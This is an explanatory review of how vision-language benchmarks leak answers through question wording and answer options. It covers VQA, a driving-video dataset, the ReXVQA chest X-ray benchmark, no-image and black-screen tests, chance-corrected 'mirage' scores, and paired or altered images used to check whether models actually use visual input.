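The text-only network beat people who couldn't see the image on all four. People had only common sense, whereas the network had learned the patterns of this dataset from hundreds of thousands of examples. Asking a few colleagues to guess the answers is therefore a poor way to check a dataset for leaks. Even within this one dataset, how much the image helped the model varied widely with the type of question. It added 10 points of accuracy on questions about colour but none on "Is there" and "How many" questions.

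### Questions written by people who could see the answer

In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) looked for the cause in a simpler setting, yes/no questions about clip-art scenes from the same VQA project. Always answering "yes" scored 68.7%, though random guessing can also score above 50% here because both answers earn marks when people disagree. Giving the most common answer for each question's first four words scored 75.1%, and a text-only neural network scored 78.9%. A similar network that also received a description of the whole scene scored slightly less, at 78.5%.

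Some of these regularities came from the clip art. The library contained no rain and no open doors, so the answer to a question such as "Is it raining?" was always "no". Others arose because people looked at the image before deciding what to ask. Of the 22 test questions beginning "Are there leaves on", nearly all had the answer "no", although many more scenes contained trees in full leaf than bare ones. People who saw a leafy tree did not think to ask about its leaves. Questions about unusual objects tend to have the answer "yes", because someone is likely to ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture only when there is one.

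Clever Hans got the right answer only when his questioner knew it. The writers of VQA questions also knew the answers, and they unintentionally gave hints through the questions they chose to ask. These hints are harder to remove than the horse's cues. Von Osten gave his cue after asking the question, so Pfungst could remove it by using a questioner who didn't know the answer. In a VQA dataset, the cue remains whoever presents the question to the model, because it is in the choice of question. The equivalent of Pfungst's control would be to collect questions from people who haven't seen the image.

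Such questions arise when a blind person photographs something and asks about it, a use Agrawal and colleagues had in mind when they proposed the task. A blind person can't see that a tree is bare and choose to ask about its leaves for that reason. A model that has learned to rely on sighted writers' choices would lose that advantage with blind users, the people who most need it to read the image.

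Goyal and colleagues point out that even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the whole dataset, a model could still learn that "Is there a clock" is usually answered "yes" and "Is the man standing" is usually answered "no". The answers have to vary for each question, so Goyal and colleagues built the second version of the dataset from pairs of similar images with different answers to the same question.

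### How answer options leak

Multiple-choice questions add another source of cues, because someone has to invent the wrong answers, or distractors. If the distractors for "What sport is the man playing?" are "purple", "3" and "on the table", a model can pick the right answer without the picture because only one option is a sport.

Agrawal and colleagues anticipated this when they gave each question 18 options. They got plausible wrong answers by asking three people to answer the question without seeing the image. They also added the ten most popular answers in the dataset to every list, so that a model could not identify yes/no questions by the presence of "yes" and "no" among the options. They filled the remaining places with random answers from other questions. Their best text-only network still scored higher with options (55.9%) than on open questions (50.4%). Some increase is inevitable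 when a model can rule answers out, so at most part of it reflects a flaw in the options.

A dataset's makers can look for a known cue, such as a right answer that is longer than the rest, and correct it. Cues that nobody can identify are harder to deal with. They have become more common now that language models write the questions, since a model may phrase the true option slightly differently from the false ones.

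Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, found a severe example at Zoox, a self-driving car company. They had about 60,000 ten-second video clips of traffic seen from above, each labelled with what one road user was doing, such as changing lane or reversing. Google's VLM Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a correct answer in ordinary English. It then received the question, the video and the correct answer, and wrote three distractors.

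The team confirmed that the correct answer was equally likely to be in each of the four positions, and found no giveaways such as differences in length or jargon in a random sample. Then they gave the questions to existing VLMs without the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, a smaller Gemini model 32.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from a different developer, 29.6%, against a chance level of 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the options, and its higher score suggests that features of its own style helped it guess.

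These scores greatly understated the problem. Kulgod and colleagues next trained a small VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the questions together with their videos. With the video, it scored 93.8% on held-out questions. With the video blanked out, it scored 91.9%, or 66.9 points above chance. Expert labellers who answered 360 of the questions in the usual way averaged only 88.7%. (The 91.9% leaves out questions that offered "not visible" as an option, since this would be a reasonable answer to a blank video.)

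To fix this, the team replaced the invented distractors with correct answers from other clips, choosing clips with a different label and changing the name of the road user to match. Every option had now been written as a correct answer to some question, so its style no longer distinguished true from false. A model trained on the revised questions scored 27.9% without the video, 2.9 points above chance.

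Training on the repaired data also changed how the model answered questions about a blank video. When "not visible" was among the wrong options, the model trained on the original data still picked the intended answer 64.7% of the time. The model trained on the repaired data did so 0.2% of the time and almost always chose "not visible", which is the sensible answer when there is nothing to see.

Accuracy with the video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%. Part of that drop may reflect harder distractors, but the original score had clearly overstated how well the model could read traffic. When the team trained the image encoder and projector as well as the language model, accuracy recovered to 88.1%, which shows that the clips contained the information the model needed. Accuracy without the video stayed close to chance, at 29.5%. Gemini's distractors may have been unusually easy to spot because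 the overhead view was unfamiliar to it, and Kulgod and colleagues tested only one small model on one task, so the size of the effect elsewhere remains unknown.

### A text-only model at the top of a chest X-ray benchmark

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger dataset, with about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. Here too, a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote the questions and options, using the radiologists' written reports. The team withheld the X-rays to keep the model from inventing findings based on them.

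Radiologists helped Pal and colleagues revise the instructions to GPT-4o twelve times, and automatic checks rejected questions that did not seem to require specialist interpretation. The team then tested eight VLMs on about 41,000 private questions. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored highest, at 83.2%, and the next best scored 66.6%. On a random sample of 200 cases, MedGemma scored 83.8%, while three radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Pal and colleagues describe this as the first time that AI had consistently outperformed expert readers of chest X-rays.

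None of the eight was a text-only model. The checks tested whether a question needed a radiologist's knowledge, not whether it needed the X-ray.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *Mirage*. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that cannot take in images. It came out in September 2024, some nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is very unlikely to have included the questions. They fine-tuned the model (continued its training on new examples) on 100,000 of the roughly 573,000 questions in the public training set, with all the images removed. The training went through the examples three times, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and ran on a single desktop-sized computer.

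They then tested the model on the public and private test questions, none of which it had trained on. It ranked first on the benchmark, ahead of every frontier VLM in the comparison, including some more than a hundred times its size. It also beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. If these were the three residents, whose scores average 70.9%, and if the 10% means percentage points, the model scored above 80%.

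The model also explained its answers by describing what the X-ray supposedly showed. Asadi and colleagues found some of these explanations indistinguishable from the reference explanations in the dataset, so a convincing description of an X-ray is poor evidence that a model used the image.

### What training on the benchmark's own questions proves

The test questions were new to the model, so it can't simply have memorised their answers. It must have learned regularities that the training and test questions share. The result shows that, with enough training, a model can use the text of ReXVQA alone to get a score that would otherwise look like expert reading of X-rays.

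It does not show what the regularities are. Some may resemble those in the driving study, since GPT-4o was also given the right answer when it wrote the wrong ones. Pal and colleagues guarded against one form of this by not testing GPT-4o itself. But the driving study suggests that this precaution is too weak, because a small model from another developer learned Gemini's patterns thoroughly after training on examples. Other regularities may reflect sound medical knowledge. About a fifth of the questions concern differential diagnosis, working out which conditions could explain a set of findings. If a question states the findings, a well-read doctor could often answer it without the X-ray. Common conditions are also more often the right answer, both in the dataset and in hospitals.

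One way to separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of GPT-4o's habits of phrasing would be to have different people write new questions about the same X-rays. Only medical knowledge would still help the text-only model answer them.

The comparison with the residents also needs care, because the model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source and the residents had not. An early review by Pal and colleagues found more than one valid answer in 10.8% of 120 sample questions. On such questions, a resident has to guess which answer the writer had in mind, while a model that has learned the writer's habits has an advantage unrelated to medicine. The team revised its procedure after the review and later found only two errors in 300 questions, so ambiguous questions can explain little of the gap unless others went unnoticed. A sample of 200 cases also leaves a margin of error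 of several points on each resident's score.

This experiment does not show that the frontier VLMs answer ReXVQA questions from the text. They scored lower than the small text-only model, so they did not exploit the textual cues as fully as it did. They may have used the X-rays, some of the cues, or both. The driving study shows how much training can matter. Without the video, existing VLMs scored at most 38.1% on the original questions, while a trained one scored 91.9%. Asadi and colleagues go too far when they say that their text-only model casts doubt on the visual reasoning of current AI models in general. However, they also have separate evidence from frontier VLMs, which kept much of their accuracy on other benchmarks when the images were withheld, and they state that they are not claiming models never use images.

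The experiment does undermine the use of ReXVQA scores as evidence of skill with X-rays. A VLM that scores 83% may be reading them well, but a model that can't read them can score about as high. The claim that AI had overtaken expert readers rested on the 83% score.

The result matters most for developers who fine-tune a VLM on questions like these, because a VLM that can answer from the text gains little in training from learning to read the images. This seems to have happened with the driving model, which was trained with video but learned to answer almost as well without it. However, its score on blank video shows only what it can do without visual input, and it may have made some use of the video when it had one.

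## Tests that withhold the image

Training a text-only model on a dataset shows how much a system can learn from the questions alone. Researchers use a no-image test to measure how well an existing VLM answers those questions without the images. This test requires no training, so anyone who can use a model can run it. Interpreting the results is harder, mainly because a model that guesses is sometimes right.

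### Ways to withhold an image

The simplest test is to send the question alone. The model then receives ordinary text, and only the wording suggests that there should be an image. Some researchers instead send a blank image or a video of black frames, which keeps the usual format and gives the model a chance to notice that the picture is empty. The choice affects the result. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, on geometry problems. The model scored 17.5% with the diagrams, 9.0% with a plain grey image and 6.8% with no image.

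A third option is to replace the image with random noise. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) did this with questions about ordinary and counterintuitive scenes. Models averaged about 95% on the ordinary scenes without seeing them, and did much worse on the counterintuitive ones. Guessing what is typical usually gives the right answer for an ordinary scene, so a model's no-image score depends on how typical a dataset's images are.

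Researchers also have to decide how to score a model that doesn't answer. When Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions without images, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response 79% of the time. Counting these responses as wrong gives GPT-5.5 a low no-image score, no matter how much the text reveals about the answers. Requiring a model to pick an option raises the score, because it turns refusals into guesses. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 laboratory questions with and without the images. Their prompt asked for an answer, so they measured accuracy separately from how often responses mentioned missing evidence.

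### Diagram questions with a blank image

Chi and colleagues used blank images to test for the Clever Hans shortcut on their Wikipedia diagrams. They restricted the test to entity recognition, which asks about the basic elements of a diagram, because general knowledge should help least there. Fifteen open VLMs with 3 to 90 billion parameters answered four-option questions, so chance accuracy was 25%.

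The models averaged 80.6% with the diagrams. Some did about as well with blank images, and Chi and colleagues put the overall effect of the shortcut at about 15%. They give no formula for this figure. If it means percentage points above chance, the models averaged about 40% on blank images.

These questions had already passed a filter meant to remove such cases. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote them, tried each one twice without the diagram, with the options in a different order each time. Chi and colleagues discarded a diagram if Gemini answered its entity question correctly both times. They then repeated the check with the accompanying Wikipedia text. This filter catches strong cues better than weak ones. If a hint lets Gemini succeed half the time, the question has a 75% chance of surviving one check (1 − 0.5²). Gemini may also have missed cues that other models can use. The cues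 weren't obvious to people either. Four annotators looked at 300 of the diagrams and judged that, for 79% to 100% of them depending on the annotator, all the questions needed the diagram.

The ITV4 example comes from this test. A model without the graph correctly chose teal as the channel's colour, which Chi and colleagues attribute to superficial language patterns.

The ITV4 model's answer looks more like a guess with a justification attached than reasoning by elimination, which *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a common way to answer questions about unseen videos. A model asked where someone is pouring cooking oil, for example, can rule out the sink, the floor and the counter, which leaves the wok. That takes some knowledge of cooking, and is more than a surface pattern. The ITV4 model argued only that the channel's colour would be distinct from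 the others, which could be true of any of the four options and so rules none of them out. The model may also have remembered the channel's branding or picked up on how Gemini phrases true and false options.

More trials could separate these explanations. A pure guess would change when the options were reshuffled, whereas a model that remembered the branding would still pick the right colour if the wrong ones were replaced. Without such trials, the 15% may include answers that don't come from surface patterns.

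### Questions about images that were never sent

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models point out that an image is missing. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions about images that do not exist, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and paintings. They sent each question as plain text with no further instructions, and used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither.

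All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. When Asadi and colleagues added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates reached 90% to 100%. The answers were specific but inconsistent. When asked to identify the celestial object in the image, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. Many of the medical answers reported diseases.

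The rate depends on the interface as well as the model. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interfaces, except when the prompt included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". The judge, GPT-5, was asked only about uncertainty and missing images, so it could count a confident general answer as a mirage even if the answer described no picture. Asadi and colleagues reduced this risk by adding "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions, such as one about the phase of the moon.

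The questions in Phantom-0 have no right answers, so a high mirage rate does not show that a model can answer questions correctly from their wording. It also does not show that the model neglects images when they are provided.

### The mirage score and the correction for chance

Asadi and colleagues tested how often Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer correctly without images, using six existing benchmarks, three medical and three general. They defined the mirage score as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The prompts were the same with and without the images, and included instructions to answer from the image and, in the multiple-choice benchmarks, to select exactly one option.

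On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

The prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate comparison on two medical benchmarks without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt included the benchmark's name than when it didn't. This suggests that the model had learned either the general patterns of these public benchmarks or some of their questions during training.

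Lucky guesses inflate mirage scores. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. Suppose a model scores 75% by reading the images and guesses at random when they are missing. It scores 50% without them, so its mirage score is 67% (50/75), even though it got no clues from the text.

The remedy is to subtract the chance level c from both accuracies:

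corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

The coin-tossing model then scores zero. Ye and colleagues applied this formula to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without correction, the model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a collection of mathematics problems with diagrams. After correction, the figures were 27% and 66%, so BLINK was much less vulnerable than MathVerse, although the two had looked about equal.

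The same calculation works for frontier models. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images. That is 43.8%, compared with 61.5% with images, so its mirage score is 71%. The questions have five options, which makes the chance level 20%, and the corrected score is

(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 23.8 / 41.5 ≈ 57%.

Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to do this for three models on three benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, also has five answer options. They describe a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects.

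| Benchmark and model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
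| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

Asadi and colleagues claim that for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%. In the table, however, Gemini 3 Pro's mirage score is below 50% on both medical benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The claim does not hold for these figures, although the no-image counts come from a later experiment in the same paper, and a separate run could have given different results.

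Whether the text contributes more than the images also depends on how lucky guesses are counted. If they don't count as a contribution from the text, the text contributes more only where the corrected score is above 50%, which is true of five of the nine cases.

Whether the text or the images contribute more to GPT-5.1's score on MMMU-Pro depends on the number of answer options. With four options, the corrected score is 45%, so the images contribute more. The benchmark also exists in a version with up to ten options. If the accuracies in the table came from ten-option questions, chance would be about 10% and the corrected score would be 57%, so the text would contribute more.

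The correction assumes that a model with no useful cue guesses at random. If the model sometimes declines to answer instead, it will score lower than random guessing would, and the corrected score will understate how much the text helps. Even so, all nine corrected scores are well above zero, so these models got a substantial part of their accuracy without the image.

### Guessing openly and answering as if the image were there

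To find questions that do not need the image, benchmark makers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this guess mode with what they call mirage mode, in which the prompt does not mention that the image is missing. In guess mode, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason.

GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks in the table. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 and in guess mode in 5, and tied in 2. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur about one time in a thousand, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

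Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model operates in two ways. When it detects that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it behaves as if there were an image, it also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. This would explain the result, but so would several simpler hypotheses.

The guess prompt did more than make the model aware that the image was missing. It also asked for a written reason, and it came after instructions that still told the model to answer from the image, so the model received conflicting instructions. A model told that the image is missing may also refuse more often, and a refusal can't be right by chance. Inventing an image may also help the model use knowledge it already has. A student who pictures a typical slide of a disease may remember more about the disease than one who is told to guess, even without having learned anything about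 how examiners write questions.

An experiment could test the last account by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to imagine the most likely image before answering. If accuracy recovered, awareness of the missing image would not be the cause of the drop. Repeating the comparison with other models would also help, since Asadi and colleagues report it only for GPT-5.1.

Whatever the explanation, a benchmark maker who asks a model to guess will probably overlook some questions that the model can answer without the image when it isn't told the image is missing.

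### Black screens and shuffled frames

In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) ran the largest of these tests on video. Twenty models answered 600 four-option questions from the Video-MME benchmark, once with the video and once with a black screen. The models whose size is known have 2 to 78 billion parameters. Lee calls the difference in accuracy between the two conditions the visual dependency gap.

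The gap between scores with and without the video ranged from −5 to 33 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.0% with the video and 33.3% without it, only 8 points above chance. Nemotron Nano 12B scored 44.0% and 41.5%, so the video barely helped. Two very large models had gaps at or below zero, but Lee had compressed them to fit in memory, which may have damaged their vision.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model gains from the video. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-2B were almost equally accurate with the video, at 51.4% and 51.3%, but it raised their accuracy by 11 and 22 points respectively.

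Lee's statistical argument for the same conclusion is less convincing. On another benchmark, MVBench, InternVL2-8B was reliably more accurate than Qwen2-VL-7B with the video (p = 0.0003), but the two did not reliably differ on black screens (p = 0.53). Lee takes this as proof that accuracy and visual dependence are separate. But if the two models score about the same without the video, the one that scores higher with it must lose more accuracy when it is removed, so in this pair the more accurate model was also the more visually dependent.

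Results varied widely by type of question. In the three models Lee studied most closely, the video added 38 to 46 points on questions about the attributes of objects, but only 0 to 9 on questions about the order and timing of events. On MVBench without the video, models reached 86% on questions about scene transitions, because the wording reveals what happens, but scored 28% on questions about changes of state.

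To find out what information the models used from the video, Lee added two intermediate conditions. One repeated a single frame for the whole video, and the other showed all the usual frames in random order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 33.3% with a black screen, 42.5% with one frame, 57.2% with shuffled frames and 63.0% with the original video. The largest gain came from having several different frames, and putting them in the right order added 5.8 points.

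Across the 16 models tested in all four conditions, the right order changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +7.8 points, with an average of 2.3. Lee describes this as near zero and concludes that no current architecture uses temporal order. "Near zero" is fair for most of these models, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 7.8 points, or 47 more correct answers out of 600, which is hard to dismiss.

The small average may also reflect the questions. If frames in any order are enough to answer a question, even a model that follows events perfectly gains nothing from the right order. Lee accepts this and criticises the benchmarks more than the models. The models also saw only one frame every four seconds. When Lee raised the rate to as many as 24 frames per second for some models, the gap between scores with the video and with a black screen did not grow consistently on temporal questions. Because this comparison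 did not use shuffled frames, it does not directly measure the value of order at higher rates.

Video can even lower accuracy. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, an audit of traffic-video benchmarks, found that on one benchmark, MM-AU, several open models were consistently more accurate without the video, and that adding more frames made them less accurate. Their mirage scores would be above 100%. These models were using the video badly rather than ignoring it, since a model that ignored it would score the same with or without it.

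### Removing questions that models can answer without the image

Benchmark designers can remove questions that do not need the image. MMStar (2024) consists of questions selected because they seemed to require it. MMMU-Pro (2025) started from the older MMMU benchmark and removed questions that text-only models could answer. These filters depend on the models available at the time. On the filtered questions of MMMU-Pro, the three models in the table still scored 45% to 50% without images.

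According to Zhang and colleagues, Video-MME's makers also filtered out questions that a leading model could answer without the video. GPT-5 now scores 48.2% on it from the text alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. They conclude that 40–60% of the questions in such benchmarks can be answered from text, but that figure includes lucky guesses. If GPT-5 can answer a fraction k of the questions from the text and picks at random among four options for the rest, then k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.482, so k is about 31%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, k is about 44%.

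Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean, which filters a benchmark anew for each set of models being compared. Every model first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then remove each question that at least one model got right, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

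Guessing accounts for much of these percentages, so they don't measure only how much the text gives away. A random guesser gets a five-option question wrong 80% of the time. Three independent guessers all get it wrong 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so B-Clean would remove 49% of a benchmark whose text contained no cues. With four options it would remove 58%.

The overlap between the models is also informative. If MicroVQA consisted of some questions that anyone can answer from the text and others that nobody can, the three models would succeed on the same questions, and B-Clean would remove about 45%, the score of the best model. If their successes were completely unrelated, it would remove

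1 − (0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679) ≈ 79%.

B-Clean actually removed 77% of MicroVQA. So the models mostly succeeded on different questions there, as they would if luck and individual habits played a large part. Their successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks. If the successes had been unrelated, B-Clean would have removed 82% of MedXpertQA-MM and 85% of MMMU-Pro, about 8 and 10 points more than it did.

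Ahmed and colleagues compared the rule with chance on their own ten collections, using five models. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, whereas with five random guessers it would have flagged 69.9%. Models can fall below chance on this measure because they sometimes decline to answer or return nothing. So neither a low count nor a high one proves how many of the questions contain cues.

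The selection also distorts the scores on the remaining questions. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the whole of MicroVQA but only 15.4% on the B-Clean version, below the chance level of 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored 22.1% and 23.2% on B-Clean. Because of the distortion, these low scores don't show that the models are unable to interpret microscope images.

To see why that would be a mistake, imagine a model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same text. B-Clean removes every question for which that answer is right. On the remaining questions the model scores 0%, whereas a model that guessed afresh each time would still score about 20%. Real models are somewhere in between. When GPT-5.1 cannot work out an answer from the image, it may fall back on the option the text suggests, and the filter has ensured that this option is usually wrong. (A guesser's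 score on 240 questions also varies by about five points either way, so 15.4% is not clearly below chance.)

Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Even those comparisons are fragile. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on two of the three benchmarks, which they see as a sign that cues in the text had inflated the original rankings. After filtering, the two models were about 5 questions apart out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and 10 out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM.

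Such a filter would be more selective if it discarded only the tasks that a model passes repeatedly without the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model attempted 522 visual reasoning tasks three times without the images. It passed 67 of them at least once but only 4 every time. A rule like B-Clean's, applied to all three attempts, would discard all 67, most of them because of a lucky guess between two options, while a rule that required three successes would discard only the 4. On five-option questions, a random guesser succeeds three times in a row only once in 125. The options have to be reshuffled between attempts, though, because a model that always picks the third one would otherwise repeat a lucky answer.

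### Larger and newer models

Researchers disagree about whether larger models depend less on the text. Chi and colleagues found that larger models depend on it slightly less. With a blank image, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored lower than the 3-billion version. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite trend on video benchmarks. Larger or newer models mainly improved their accuracy without the video, while the extra accuracy they gained from watching it often stayed the same or fell.

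The difference may come from the questions. Chi and colleagues chose questions on which knowledge should help little, so larger models gained no advantage from knowing more when the image was blank. Many of the video questions test expert knowledge, and a model that knows more should do better on them even if its vision has not changed. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.7% on Video-MMMU, which uses academic videos, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.1%. Random choice would score 9.8%.

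Neither size nor age reliably predicts how much a model relies on the text. Among the uncompressed models in Lee's results, the gap between scores with the video and with a black screen grew from 21 to 30 points as Qwen2.5-VL went from 3 to 7 billion parameters. In InternVL2 it grew from 22 to 27 points between 2 and 8 billion, but grew no further at 26 billion. The next generation of Qwen models had smaller gaps than Qwen2.5-VL at every size. In the table above, however, Gemini 3 Pro did worse without images than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, and better with them.

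In tests on newer open models, the effect of removing the image varied by task. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash with and without images. Without images, accuracy fell by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks that need them and barely changed on three others. On one of those three, every model scored 0% in both conditions, so the unchanged score reflects failure on the task, not success from the text. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a fixed-layout, five-option task about volumes. The paper treats this kind of result as a shortcut based on the position of the right answer.

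### Why a right answer without the image is not enough

In Lee's test, a VLM answered about 30% of the Video-MME questions correctly both with and without the video. The model may have used the text both times, or it may have guessed from the text when the video was withheld and read the answer from the video when it was available.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows that the second possibility is real. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. One group trained with the diagrams. Another was given a grey rectangle in place of every diagram, so it could not have learned anything from the diagrams during this training.

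The copies trained on grey rectangles improved by 12.5 percentage points when tested with real diagrams, about half the 23.8 points gained by those trained with diagrams. When Ye and colleagues replaced the test diagrams with grey rectangles as well, the improvement shrank to 1.4 points. The copies had become better at answering questions with diagrams, even though they had trained without any, and had not simply learned to exploit the wording.

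A no-image test can show that the text is enough to answer correctly, but not that a model relies on the text when it also has the image. Pfungst removed the suspected cue by hiding the questioner from the horse, and the horse stopped answering correctly. The no-image test instead keeps the suspected cue, the text, and removes the image, which is the legitimate source of information. To find out which one a model follows when it has both, an experimenter has to pair text and images that suggest different answers.

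## Tests that change the image and keep the question

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the text or the image by asking the same question about an original image and a counterfactual one. Because the wording stays the same, any change in the answer must come from the image or from random variation in the model's output, which researchers can measure by repeating the question with the same image.

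Cues in the wording can't help a model get both answers right. Suppose the right answers for the two images are a₁ and a₂. A model that uses only the question q gives these answers the same probabilities whichever image it receives, so its expected accuracy over the pair is

[p(a₁|q) + p(a₂|q)] / 2.

The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so this accuracy can't exceed 50%. A cue that points to a₁ raises accuracy on one image and lowers it on the other.

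The question has to be about the picture shown. If a strawberry has been recoloured blue, "blue" is the right answer to "What colour is the strawberry in this picture?" and "red" is the right answer to "What colour are strawberries usually?" *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses both kinds of question. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the model may have ignored the image or used it and missed the alteration.

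### Pairs of similar photographs

Goyal and colleagues used this design for VQA v2, the second version of the VQA dataset. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original one. The workers picked an image for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the image contains a woman. Ten more workers then answered the question for the chosen image. Because the two images are similar, a model has to detect a particular difference between them to answer correctly for both.

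The researchers tested several models on the original and the paired data. MCB, which had won a VQA competition in 2016, was the most accurate. The table gives its accuracy in percent beside that of a model given only the question.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB | MCB's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 60.4 | 12.2 |
| Original | Paired | 41.4 | 54.2 | 12.8 |
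| Paired, same size as original | Paired | 41.5 | 56.1 | 14.6 |
| Paired, full size | Paired | 43.0 | 59.1 | 16.1 |

MCB lost about 6 points when the test images came in pairs, and Goyal and colleagues concluded that existing models had learned strong language biases. The question-only model's loss of about 7 points supports their conclusion. That model never received the images, so harder images can't explain its loss. But MCB's lead over the question-only model, a rough measure of what the image contributed, did not shrink. MCB seems to have lost some of the help it got from the words and kept the help it got from the images.

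Training on the paired data brought MCB almost back to its original score. Pairing added 1.9 points when the amount of training data stayed the same, and doubling the data added another 3.1, so less than half of the recovery came from the pairing.

These averages also don't show how often a model answered correctly for both images in a pair, which is the most useful result. A model could score 59% by getting both right in 18% of pairs and exactly one right in the other 82%, which would be little better than ignoring the images. It could also score 59% by getting both right in 59% of pairs and neither in the rest.

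The dataset has two flaws. First, workers found no suitable partner among the 24 images for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was too small to appear in similar pictures, and sometimes the different answer was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. As a result, many of the questions with the strongest language priors stayed unpaired, and a model can still answer those from the words. Second, in about 9% of cases, the ten workers' most common answer for the new image was the same as for the old one.

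A collection of ordinary photographs can't supply many purple bananas. To test the strongest priors, someone has to make the pictures.

### Familiar objects with one detail altered

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, made 464 test pictures, most of them showing something familiar with one detail changed, such as a three-legged chicken or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. They used image generators for the animals and logos, and mostly computer code for the other five domains: flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. People checked all the generated pictures, because image generators also tend to draw the familiar version. When asked for an Audi logo with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports the same difficulty.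 That team accepted 88.9% of candidate pictures with an altered colour but only 36.4% of those with an altered count.

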